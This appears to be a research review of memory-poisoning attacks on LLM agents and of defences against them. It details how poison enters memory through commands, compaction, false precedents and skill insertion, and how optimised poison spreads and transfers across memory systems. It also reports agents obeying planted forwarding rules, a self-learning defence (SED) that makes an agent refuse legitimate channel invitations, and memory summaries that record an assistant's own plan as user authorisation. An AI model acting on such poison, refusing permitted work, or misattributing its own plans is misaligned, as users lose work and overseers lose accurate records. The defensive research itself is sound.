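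The differences between models do not mainly reflect how their developers trained them. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models each ran in a setup that imitated their own provider's system prompt and document format, partly reconstructed from leaks. Kimi and DeepSeek shared a generic setup derived from the GPT one. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the three provider setups without adding a defence, GPT-5.5's writing rate was 97% in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. The GPT-style setup shows an uploaded document as plain text with nothing around it, which probably makes a note at the end easy to mistake for the user's own words.

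Some of Claude's resistance did seem to come from the model itself. In the GPT-style setup, Claude saved 56% of the false facts about agent actions, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the cause, but Anthropic's training data isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it included attacks like these.

The defensive prompts were also tested only at the write stage, so the tests don't show whether training would stop an agent from using a false memory it has already saved, which may need a separate defence. Kimi and DeepSeek have open weights, so researchers could fine-tune either one on the same notes and repeat the adapted attack to compare weight training with a prompt under the same conditions.

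## MPBench and MemoryDojo: how memory changes the attack a model must resist

In the sleeper attacks, a note in a document openly asked the assistant to save a false fact. But agents also save things nobody asked them to save, and memory software often rewrites what it saves. A model trained to resist these explicit requests may therefore later encounter poison in a form its training didn't cover. Two memory-poisoning benchmarks from 2026, MPBench and MemoryDojo, measure how this happens. Neither involved training an agent, so they show what training would have to cover but not how well it would work.

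### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four write channels, the kinds of event that lead an agent to store something. An agent may follow an instruction to store text. It may decide for itself what to store under a standing policy in its system prompt, such as to save anything relevant. It may summarize a long conversation when the conversation no longer fits in the model's input or the session ends. Or it may turn a task it has just finished into a "skill", a set of steps to reuse on similar tasks.

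MPBench has six classes of attack on these channels. An explicit command tells the agent to remember something, for example that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. A conditional command tells the agent to save that same preference if the user answers "yes" or "ok", which the user is likely to do at some point. Compaction poisoning repeats a claim in several wordings so that the summary presents it as important.

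The other attacks contain no command. A fact injection might be a guide to an office network that says re-entering a password at a certain website is standard procedure. A false precedent is a log of an earlier, supposedly successful task that included a step fetching a file from the attacker's site. Skill insertion gets a step like that into a task the agent really carries out and then saves as a skill. An agent that revises its skills after each use may build later steps around the bad one.

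MPBench runs these attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In each of the 3,240 cases, the agent reads the attacker's text in one session and receives a request on a related subject in a second. In the table, "written" is the share of cases in which the false content reaches memory, which Dash and colleagues call the "attack success rate". "Used" is the share of written cases in which the agent's later response reflects the false content.

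| Attack class | Write channel | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: written | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | Instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Fact injection | Policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
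| Skill insertion | Skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class gives an average end-to-end rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents use the same model, so the difference comes from the software and prompts around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and starts compacting at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when its model calls a search tool.

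Putting memory in the system prompt would be a particular problem for a model trained with Meta-SecAlign or SecPO, because a poisoned memory would return in a part of the input the model has learned to trust. Nobody has tested this combination.

### Filters for attacks that contain no command

Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed for prompt injection, then retrained or adapted three of them on memory-poisoning data. Each defence uses a separate model to detect or remove suspicious text and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. These models range from PIGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, to the 70-billion-parameter language model used by PromptArmor. In the table, "overt" attacks are the two kinds of command and compaction poisoning, and "disguised" attacks are the other three.

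| Filter | Overt attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. That seems too pessimistic about the two smaller filters. After retraining, PIGuard caught two and a half times as many disguised attacks, and CommandSans caught more attacks of both kinds while raising far fewer false alarms. But every filter still missed more than half of the disguised attacks. The study also doesn't report testing the filters on a class of attack left out of retraining,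 so the gains are little evidence of whether the training transfers to new kinds of attack.

An agent with adversarially trained weights might do better than a filter, because it receives both the planted text and the later request. But it would need different training from SecPO, which doesn't teach a model to distinguish false claims from true ones.

### What is left when the source label disappears

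Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both depend on the software to mark untrusted text, but memory software can lose that mark when it rewrites an email as a plain statement about the user.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this laundering. In their example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow when setting up monitoring, and the memory writer records it as "user workflow memory". They had six open models write memories using a prompt that asked for helpful memories but didn't ask for a record of sources. In cases built from AgentDojo tasks, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

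Rewriting sometimes weakened the attack too. With raw text in memory, the agent carried out the harmful action in every AgentDojo case. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell to 49.0%, but it was still 93.3% on synthetic cases. Applying a prompt-injection filter to the rewritten memories changed neither rate.

Memory systems differ in how much source information they keep. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Supermemory stores the passage behind each memory and ByteRover keeps a record for every entry, but Mastra loses all source information when it condenses its log. Agents without a memory feature can also lose this information. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that coding agents must summarise sessions that grow too long, and that the summary merges text from every source into one account.

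The same mistake happens without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory writers recorded permissions that nobody had granted. It also cites a user of OpenAI's Codex who found that a summary had recorded the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation.

Once the label is gone, a true preference and a false one may leave behind the same kind of record $m$. If the user makes the same request $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ receives the same input in both cases, so

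$$P(\text{follow} \mid m, x, \text{true}) = P(\text{follow} \mid m, x, \text{false}) = f_\theta(m, x)$$

The left side is the share of true preferences that the agent honours, and the middle is the attack success rate once the agent has retrieved the record. Training can lower one only by lowering the other. If training cuts the share of such records that the model follows from 90% to 5%, the model obeys only 5% of the false ones but also ignores 95% of the true ones.

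This is the extreme case, since real records often keep some clue, such as an odd address or a conflict with another memory, that a model can learn to use. The model can also ask the user before doing anything risky. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* reports that Louck proved a more general result, that no defence based on a memory's content or line of descent is sound once laundering can occur. The software has to attach the origin to each memory when it writes it. A trained model that reads only a memory's text judges it by content, so training may reduce the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee that none succeed.

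Keeping the label isn't enough by itself either. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* tested an attack, PipePoison, on agents that marked memories from tools as untrusted and gave them less weight in planning. The attack succeeded in 51% to 56% of cases, compared with 67% to 73% without the defence.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) suggests one reason. Memory writers remove doubt as well as attribution, so a remark that a user "noted" Alice's admin clearance becomes "Alice's clearance is admin". GPT-4o-mini, for example, removed the hedging from four of five sentences but kept the attribution in three. In a test that separated the two changes, the agent responded to the loss of doubt but not to the loss of attribution.

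Those agents were not specifically trained to use labels. A developer could write pairs of examples with the same sentence in memory, labeled in one as the user's statement and in the other as text from an email, and train the model to follow only the first. This might not be easy, because Zhao and colleagues' memory manager had access to the sender of each message, and training still made it more likely to accept a change that someone else had reported in the speaker's name.

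### The same poison in five memory systems

MPBench stops after one follow-up session. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to test what happens over many sessions and how much the outcome depends on the memory software. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that share one memory. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one domain, such as banking. Another 31 mix four domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed series after an average of 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. The poison usually enters in the first task session.

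Yang and colleagues ran both a plain attack and an optimised one. For the optimised attack, GPT-5.6 Sol received a description of the memory system and repeatedly rewrote the attack text based on how earlier versions had performed in a separate practice environment. The table gives results for agents using GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 single-domain trajectories. "Retrieved" and "carried out" are shares of all sessions after the one containing the poison.

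| Memory system | What the model receives | Retrieved, plain | Retrieved, optimised | Carried out, plain | Carried out, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions | 89.8% | 93.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | Short facts from a graph | 33.4% | 30.6% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | A core block that is always present, plus search results | 64.9% | 72.2% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 56.7% | 71.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
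| Memora | Facts, plus linked session records | 86.2% | 92.8% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The paper reports that optimisation increased attack success by about 2 to 31 percentage points. The rate on Graphiti rose by 1.6 points, an increase of about a fifth, and the rate on Letta tripled, rising by 31 points.

The optimised text helped at different stages in different systems. On Mem0, it got into memory in 77.4% of runs, up from 60.8% for the plain text. On Letta, the main change came after retrieval, with the agent carrying out the attack in 64.1% of sessions where the poison was in the model's input, up from 23.6%. A defence that worked only at the write stage would have met a harder attack on Mem0 but not on Letta, where the plain text already got into memory nearly every time.

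The optimised attacks could also look weaker in the session where the agent first read them. On Mem0, the agent immediately did what the attacker wanted in 9.7% of runs with the optimised text and 21.0% with the plain text. On Graphiti, the rates were 4.3% and 23.1%. A prompt-injection test that covers only one session would therefore have rated the more harmful text as safer. A training search that scores each candidate by the model's immediate answer, as SecPO's does, would tend to discard such texts.

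A memory full of other material weakened the attacks. When Yang and colleagues added the ordinary conversations before the mixed-domain tasks, the optimised attack's success rate on Letta fell from 14.3% of later sessions to zero. Memora had the highest rate in that test, at only 5.3%, but the attack still worked at least once in 45.2% of Memora's runs. A developer who trains or tests an agent with an empty memory may misjudge which systems are most at risk.

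### How poison changes and spreads

The same email can reach the model in different forms. Yang and colleagues describe a banking run in which Graphiti stored the attack word for word but returned facts that left it out. In a Memora run, the search didn't return the poisoned record, but it returned a harmless fact linked to that record, so the software added the record to the input. In a Letta run, the instruction became part of the core block, so the model read it again before session 20 without any search.

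Poison can also spread to new entries. Once the agent obeys a false preference, the session record includes what it did, and the memory software stores that too. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the text it sends for storage, so these entries come from the agent's later work rather than from recopying the old memory.

Among sessions that retrieved poison, an average of about 28% under the plain attack and 50% under the optimised attack retrieved at least one of these newer entries, across the five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries make the instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether deleting the newer entries made the agent more cautious.

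In the invoice example, the first poisoned session leaves one false preference in memory. After three more invoices, memory may also hold three records of the agent sending a copy to the same address, with no complaint from the user. These records are true, and they support the false preference. Training examples would need to include memories that an earlier version of the agent had already acted on, because examples with a single planted record wouldn't prepare a model for this.

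An attack's success still depends on the model. Yang and colleagues reused the texts optimised on GPT-5.6 Luna to attack three other models. On Letta, GLM-5.3 Flash received the poison in every later session but carried out the attack in 15.1% of them, whereas Luna received the poison less often but carried out the attack in 46.3%. GPT-5.4 mini with Graphiti received poison in 38.1% of later sessions and almost never acted on it. Each model also wrote the memories its own software stored, so the wording may have differed, but the gaps are large enough that training could still help considerably at the act stage.

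### Transfer between memory systems and models

MemoryDojo doesn't show whether an attack optimised for one memory system works on another. The PipePoison paper, *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, partly answers this question. It starts by observing that improving an attack at one stage can weaken it at another. Across four earlier attacks, adding words that helped retrieval lowered the share of attacks written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The writing step then removed some of those words, so retrieval fell from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version.

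PipePoison runs each draft of its poison text through a local copy of the whole process, finds the stage where the draft does worst, and rewrites it to do better there. When the local copy matched the target, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 73.4% of cases across 12 combinations of memory software and agent framework, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. Without poison, agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases.

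To test transfer, which those 12 combinations do not measure, the experimenters optimised each text on three local set-ups and ran it unchanged on eight, including some not used in the optimisation. They did this three times, changing the memory software or agent framework, then the language model or embedder, then both. The attack succeeded in 58% to 74% of cases on set-ups not used in the optimisation.

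Further optimisation made the text too specialised. When the search continued until the text met a stricter standard on the local copies, success rose from 73% to 91% on a matching target but fell from 67–69% to 46–58% on unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training could run into the same problem if a developer used only attacks heavily optimised against one memory system, although the PipePoison experiments didn't involve any training.

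The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transfers much less easily. It combines a passage about a topic, which helps retrieval, with a short string of tokens that forces a chosen answer. A gradient search finds the string, averaging over many invented contexts and positions because the string has to work wherever it appears in a long input. The table gives the success rate when the agent had retrieved the poison.

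| Models used in the search | Target model | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and 14B | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |

An attacker who doesn't know which model they are targeting can join three strings, one each for Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The combined string worked in 66% to 78% of cases on those models. But strings that fail completely on a model of another size are poor examples for training that model. PipePoison's plain-language texts look more reusable, as SecPO's saved attacks were.

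Changing only the memory system also weakened InjecMEM. The same strings succeeded in 76.6% of retrieved cases on MemoryOS and 48.6% on MemGPT. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the two systems lay out retrieved text. They designed the attack for systems that store the original wording, and say an attacker would have to adapt it for a system that heavily rewrites what it stores.

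Training on one memory system may not carry over fully to another. A model that has learned to reject poison in A-MEM's long session notes might not recognise it when it is stored as a short fact in Mem0 or a line in Letta's core block. This is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have trained an agent with one memory system and tested it with another.

If the same text can steer agents with different memory software, as PipePoison's results suggest, then what those agents finally read must have something in common that a trained model might learn to resist. But the training has to cover every form the memory software might produce, because an attacker needs only one that works.

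### What a search across sessions would cost

SecPO's search tried 240 candidate injections per training example, and each trial needed one model response. Searching for poisoned memories would take far longer if each candidate had to be followed through a whole trajectory. MemoryDojo's 93 single-domain trajectories contain 802 task sessions, an average of 8.6 each. The figures in the table are calculated from these lengths, not measured in an actual search.

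| How each candidate is tested | Sessions per candidate | Sessions for 240 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One session, as for prompt injection | 1 | 240 |
| One writing and one follow-up session, as in MPBench | 2 | 480 |
| Shortest MemoryDojo trajectory | 3 | 720 |
| Average single-domain MemoryDojo trajectory | 8.6 | about 2,070 |

For all 19,157 of SecPO's training examples, the last row would require about 40 million sessions instead of 4.6 million trials. The gap in computation would probably be wider than the gap between these counts, because an agent session usually takes several model calls and the memory software makes additional calls.

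Several changes would bring the figure down. A developer could stop testing a candidate as soon as it fails to reach memory. If a share $w$ of candidates get written and a full test lasts $n$ sessions, the average length falls to

$$1 + w(n-1)$$

At OpenClaw's write rate of 34%, a test that runs the second session only if the first writes the candidate to memory would average 1.34 sessions per candidate, or about 320 sessions for 240 candidates. On A-MEM, which writes nearly every candidate, this condition would save almost no sessions.

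A better search would need fewer candidates. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* reports an average of 4.6 rounds of rewriting when the target was known and 14.7 to 27.8 when the text had to work on unfamiliar set-ups. These rounds aren't directly comparable to SecPO's trials, because one round can involve several requests and, for transfer, three local set-ups. PipePoison also attacked models with no adversarial training, and attacks would get harder to find as that training took effect.

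Developers could also skip most of the session in which the agent saves the poison to memory. One call to the memory software can turn a candidate attack into a stored record, and one more session shows whether the agent acts on it. This still captures how the software rewrites text when storing it, which CrAIBench missed by pasting false memories straight into the input. But it wouldn't train the model to refuse to save the poison in the first place. Testing with a long memory history needn't add much work, because the developer can build the history once, save a copy and start every trial from there, as MemoryDojo does.

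Testing every example on all five of MemoryDojo's memory systems would take about 10,350 sessions per example. A developer could cover all five without increasing the total number of sessions by giving each system a fifth of the examples, but the model would then see fewer examples of how attacks appear in each system.

Short tests can't show poison spreading through later sessions, so a developer might use them only to choose candidates for longer tests. Testing 240 candidates in two sessions each and then running the best eight through average-length trajectories would take about 550 sessions per example, roughly a quarter of the 2,070 needed to run all 240 at that length. This could screen out a candidate that does little in its first follow-up session but more once the agent has built up a history of obeying it.

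## Defences that leave the model's weights unchanged

Searching for poisoned memories during training could take millions of agent sessions, and a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't change its weights. Software outside the model can instead defend memory by filtering what the agent saves, ranking suspicious records lower, or limiting what the agent can do with them. The results below concern memory poisoning unless stated otherwise.

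### Storing an instruction and acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measures separately whether an agent saves an attacker's instruction and whether it later obeys it. In the first of four sessions, the user asks the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. One of the documents it finds is a fake memo requiring that all outgoing email also go to an outside auditor. The next two sessions are unrelated. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the "auditor" in any session.

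Of 29 hosted models, 18 sent the attacker at least one email. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's address in all 40 of its runs, where the user had asked only for a draft, but never sent anything to it. When Leong supplied the content of the update and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20, although neither had done so in 40 earlier runs. A test that counts only harmful actions can therefore miss poison that would take effect under a different request.

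For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku, the attack's success was correlated with what the agent had written in its memory. The attack worked in 11 of the 17 runs where the record was a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 where the record included a request for verification or a warning, or left out the address. This doesn't show that the wording caused the difference, but it suggests that a defence could also protect later sessions by changing how an agent words its memories.

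### Six defences against one fake memo

In an earlier experiment, Leong tested six defences on nine open models, with 40 runs for each combination and one attempt per run. Every model saved the instruction, so the test covers only the later stages. Two models behaved differently when Leong reran them on a restarted system, so the last column excludes them.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, nine models | ASR, seven stable models |
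|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | Trims the user's request to its relevant parts | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser | Looks for injections in the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Document classifier | Checks each retrieved document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Document judge | Has a small language model check each document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds four security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
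| Memory Sandbox | Removes the tool that reads saved memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The first two defences missed the attack because they check only the user's request, and the poison arrived in a document. The next two did process the poisoned text but treated it as an ordinary policy. The apparent benefit of prompt hardening came entirely from one model and didn't reproduce.

The 40 runs in each cell were nearly identical, so the experiment provides closer to nine independent observations per defence than 360. It also used a single fake memo, which no one revised in response to the defences.

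More capable detectors may do better at the same point. A judge with 7 billion parameters still missed the memo every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials and raised no false alarms in 50 trials with harmless documents. Leong didn't run these larger judges inside an agent, and 50 trials with one memo don't show how they would handle a different one. Using them would also add a call to a large model for every document the agent retrieves.

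Removing the recall tool needs no extra computing, but the agent loses much of the benefit of memory. In tests without an attack, all nine models still attempted the user's email, but that task needed no saved information. Under attack, one model never reached the user's email in 40 runs. Two others were safe partly by luck, because they made up harmless forwarding rules to replace the one they couldn't read.

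The sandbox can also fail if the agent can reach the same content by another route. On three cloud-hosted models, the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs with the recall tool removed. In a separate experiment on two OpenAI models, it failed in all 905 runs with the other route closed too. An operator therefore has to restrict the content everywhere the agent might find it, and each restriction also removes some useful information.

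Leong also tried a less drastic defence, which keeps the recall tool but removes forwarding instructions and any email address that the user hasn't typed in the current message. On three models, ASR fell from 100% to zero. Leong acknowledges that an attacker could get around this simple text filter by disguising the address. In the invoice example, the filter would also delete the address of an accountant who the user wants to receive copies.

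In a further test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each followed the stored instruction in 50 of 50 runs, even when the software labelled it as unvalidated memory. When the system prompt explicitly told the models not to follow forwarding rules from memory, GPT-5.1 never followed the instruction, but GPT-4.1-mini still did every time.

### DREAM: weakening suspicious records

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe DREAM, which gradually makes suspicious memories harder to retrieve. It gives each record a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the usual similarity score by it:

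$$\text{Score}(q, m_i) = w_i \cos(v_q, v_i)$$

Here $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the vectors for the user's request and the stored record. Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each record's vector, giving $\tilde{v}_i$, and calculates a stability score:

$$R_i = \cos(\tilde{v}_i, v_i) + p_i + e^{2(\cos(\tilde{v}_i, v_i) - 1)}$$

The term $p_i$ is higher when the noisy vector stays much closer to its original position than to the average of the whole memory. DREAM treats a record as suspicious if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. It then lowers the record's weight:

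$$w_i \leftarrow w_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \lambda_0 (1 + k s_i)(1 - c_i)$$

The suspicion score $s_i$ builds up over repeated checks, and $c_i$ measures how often the record has helped with successful tasks. For the medical agent, $\lambda_0$ is 0.4 and $k$ is 10. If both scores stayed the same, a record with $s_i = 0.3$ and no history of usefulness would keep about 20% of its weight after one step and less than 1% after three. Stable records with a good history regain weight.

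The table gives results for GPT-5.4-mini. The AgentPoison rates are end to end, and the MINJA rates are cumulative over the whole attack.

| Attack and task | ASR, no defence | ASR, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU medical records | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III medical records | 100% | 0% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA questions | 60.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
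| MINJA, eICU medical records | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III medical records | 63.4% | 0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA questions | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

These are large improvements, and DREAM also worked with a second search method and a second model. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. On eICU under AgentPoison, the undefended accuracy is consistent with a score out of 24 cases and DREAM's with a score out of 187, so the two may have been measured on different sets of questions.

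It is also unclear why DREAM works. The last term in $R_i$ is calculated from $\cos(\tilde{v}_i, v_i)$, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the effect of random noise on this cosine depends almost entirely on the length of the original vector. Yet when Liu and colleagues removed that term, ASR on eICU rose from 2.1% to 77.0%, even though each of the other two terms worked well alone. The method may also depend heavily on its settings, since raising $k$ from 15 to 25 on StrategyQA cut accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%.

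The rules could also reduce the weight of true memories. If stability scores followed a bell curve, about 21% of records would fall below the threshold on each check, even in a memory with no poison. A record that had never looked suspicious but had no history of usefulness ($c_i = 0$) would lose 98% of its weight in ten steps. Liu and colleagues show that harmless memories stay near full weight, so new records presumably start with $c_i$ above zero. But a rarely needed fact, such as an allergy, might still lose weight over time.

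A false invoice preference could instead raise $c_i$, because the agent still sends the right invoice to the right customer, and the task may count as a success even though the agent adds one more recipient. With $c_i$ at 0.9 in the earlier example, the record would keep about 62% of its weight after three steps.

Liu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the stability check. They consider such an attack difficult because it would require detailed knowledge of the defence. This is weak reassurance because they have published the method and AgentPoison's attacker already knows which component turns text into vectors.

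For ten queries, DREAM took 178 seconds and used 46,484 tokens. The other defences took 214 to 433 seconds and used about 57,000 to 75,000 tokens. The slowest was a filter that measures how improbable each record is under a language model. A-MemGuard used the most tokens. It compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and discards the outliers.

### Filters and trust scores

*MIND* uses a small trained filter instead of having a large model audit every memory. The filter reads the agent's internal state after the user's request and again after each retrieved memory is added to the input. It compresses these readings and rejects memories that seem to divert the agent from the original request. For closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't see, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the text instead.

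On StrategyQA, the filter ran 20.6% faster than a language-model auditor, and the paper describes its speed and accuracy as comparable to those of an undefended agent. Its protection was more modest, as the attack success rate at the retrieval stage still averaged 19.57%. The filter's training data came from agents under AgentPoison attacks on two tasks, one of them StrategyQA, so this result is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar attack strategies.

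Like RETA's check against the user's request, the filter could also reject a true preference, such as copying invoices to an accountant, because the request doesn't mention it.

Sunil and colleagues tested two defences based on trust scores in agents that handle health records. One combines keyword rules, a language model's judgement and checks on the agent's code to decide whether to accept an entry. The other gives each stored memory a trust score, lowers it with age and leaves low-scoring memories out of the model's input. The trust threshold was hard to choose because a strict one could block every entry, while a loose one missed subtle attacks.

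No threshold can reliably separate true records from false ones if they get similar scores. For example, if true memories score between 0.5 and 0.9 and a poisoned one scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.95 blocks everything, 0.6 admits the poisoned memory, and 0.75 blocks it along with many true ones. Running the stored code again may not separate the scores much either, because a MINJA record can contain code that runs without errors but looks up the wrong patient. Trusting memories less as they age is also risky, because the oldest ones may include the user's most settled preferences.

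*When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes AM-Sentry, which combines a policy on what to save, at three levels of strictness, with an optional check on every retrieved record. Without this defence, the test attack, GhostWriter, which arrives by email, got into memory about 98% of the time and had an average activation rate of about 60%. The paper reports that AM-Sentry greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. But one of the attack emails falsely says that a colleague's address has changed, and colleagues send similar emails when their address really has changed. A policy strict enough to reject the false email would probably also reject a true one, unless the agent could check with the colleague.

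An attack can also work without any text that looks like an instruction. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added three records to a memory of 300 harmless ones. The records were worded as a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy. All three made a risky tool, such as one that shuts down a server before anyone has diagnosed the fault, look like the sensible choice. The attack reached an ASR of up to 85.9%.

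Zhang and colleagues report that the attack remained effective against three representative defences. We would expect this if those defences look mainly for commands or odd wording. A defence that checks whether memories agree might even be misled, because the attack's three records support one another.

Monitoring an agent's actions can also flag harmless work. Leong cites a related experiment with a monitor that looked for an agent reading its memory and then sending an email. Ordinary work often follows the same pattern, so the monitor flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless cases, depending on the model.

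### A defence that learns to block legitimate work

Some defences keep learning after deployment. One of these, SED, has a judge model review each task the agent finishes. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, another model writes a security rule, which SED stores and retrieves for later tasks. This takes much less compute than retraining, but the stored rules give the defence its own memory.

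In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) used a prompt injection to make an agent add an outsider to a private Slack channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but it often wrote a rule against adding people to channels at all, rather than a rule against adding them on instructions from untrusted text.

After that single episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, down from 50 of 50. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so the defence would have looked perfect if judged only by the attack success rate. In a second batch of runs, the completion rate for legitimate requests fell less, to 52%. Later harmless use raised it to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

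Noor and Jiang tested two ways of making the rules narrower. In the first, the model that writes a rule also sees a similar but legitimate request. In the second, the software checks whether each new rule is too broad before storing it, partly by testing it on invented legitimate requests. The first method raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. On another model, the first method did better, raising success from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the second. The agent still refused some legitimate requests even when the rule made the right exception, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

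The same thing can happen without an attacker. The judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and those mistakes could also become rules.

Five more direct attacks on SED failed, including false reports of harm and attempts to push a useful rule out of the search results. The weakness was in how SED generalised from a real attack. Adversarial training can similarly teach a model to refuse too much, but its developer can test the finished weights before release, whereas SED's rules change while people are using the agent.

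### When training is cheaper

Adversarial training is expensive at the start, while many outside defences add a cost to every query. If training costs $C$ and an outside defence costs $c$ per query, training becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

queries. A-MemGuard used about 2,800 more tokens per query than DREAM. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is about 0.28 cents. SecPO's training run cost very roughly $15,000, counting its 288 GPU-hours and the earlier estimate for model calls, so it would take about 5.5 million queries to match that cost. For the small Meta-SecAlign model, at about $20, it would take only about 7,000.

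A busy service might handle 5.5 million queries in days, but a small company might never handle that many. A search across whole memory trajectories could cost at least nine times as much as SecPO's, which would raise the figure to about 50 million queries. The developer also has to pay again for each new model it trains, though saved attacks can reduce the cost.

A-MemGuard took about 20 seconds longer per query than DREAM. Most adversarially trained models add no extra step, though RETA writes out its reasoning before each action. Prompt hardening adds less overhead than A-MemGuard but still gives the model more text to read in every conversation.

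The comparison on security is much less even. The tests of Leong's six defences and DREAM, and the StrategyQA test of MIND's filter, used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Noor and Jiang designed attacks specifically for SED but didn't keep revising them in response to its behaviour. Of the memory defences discussed so far, only the defensive prompts in the sleeper-memory study faced attacks found by searching with the defence in place, and some of those prompts failed badly against them.

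SecPO's 8.8% was measured against an attacker with up to 800 attempts per case, so DREAM's 2.1% against a fixed attack doesn't show that DREAM is safer. SecPO was tested on prompt injection, though, while DREAM was tested on actual poisoned memories. Nobody appears to have tested a defence outside the model and an adversarially trained model against the same adaptive attack on an agent's memory.

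### Combining outside defences with a trained model

A filter can stop poison from being stored or retrieved, and an adversarially trained model can refuse to act on any poison the filter misses. Multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the two fail independently.

In a hypothetical test with 100 attacks, 80 are blunt commands and 20 are disguised as ordinary facts. The filter misses 5% of the blunt attacks and 80% of the disguised ones. The trained model obeys 5% of the blunt attacks and 60% of the disguised ones.

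| Defence | Blunt attacks that succeed | Disguised attacks that succeed | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Trained model alone | 4 | 12 | 16% |
| Both | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8% |

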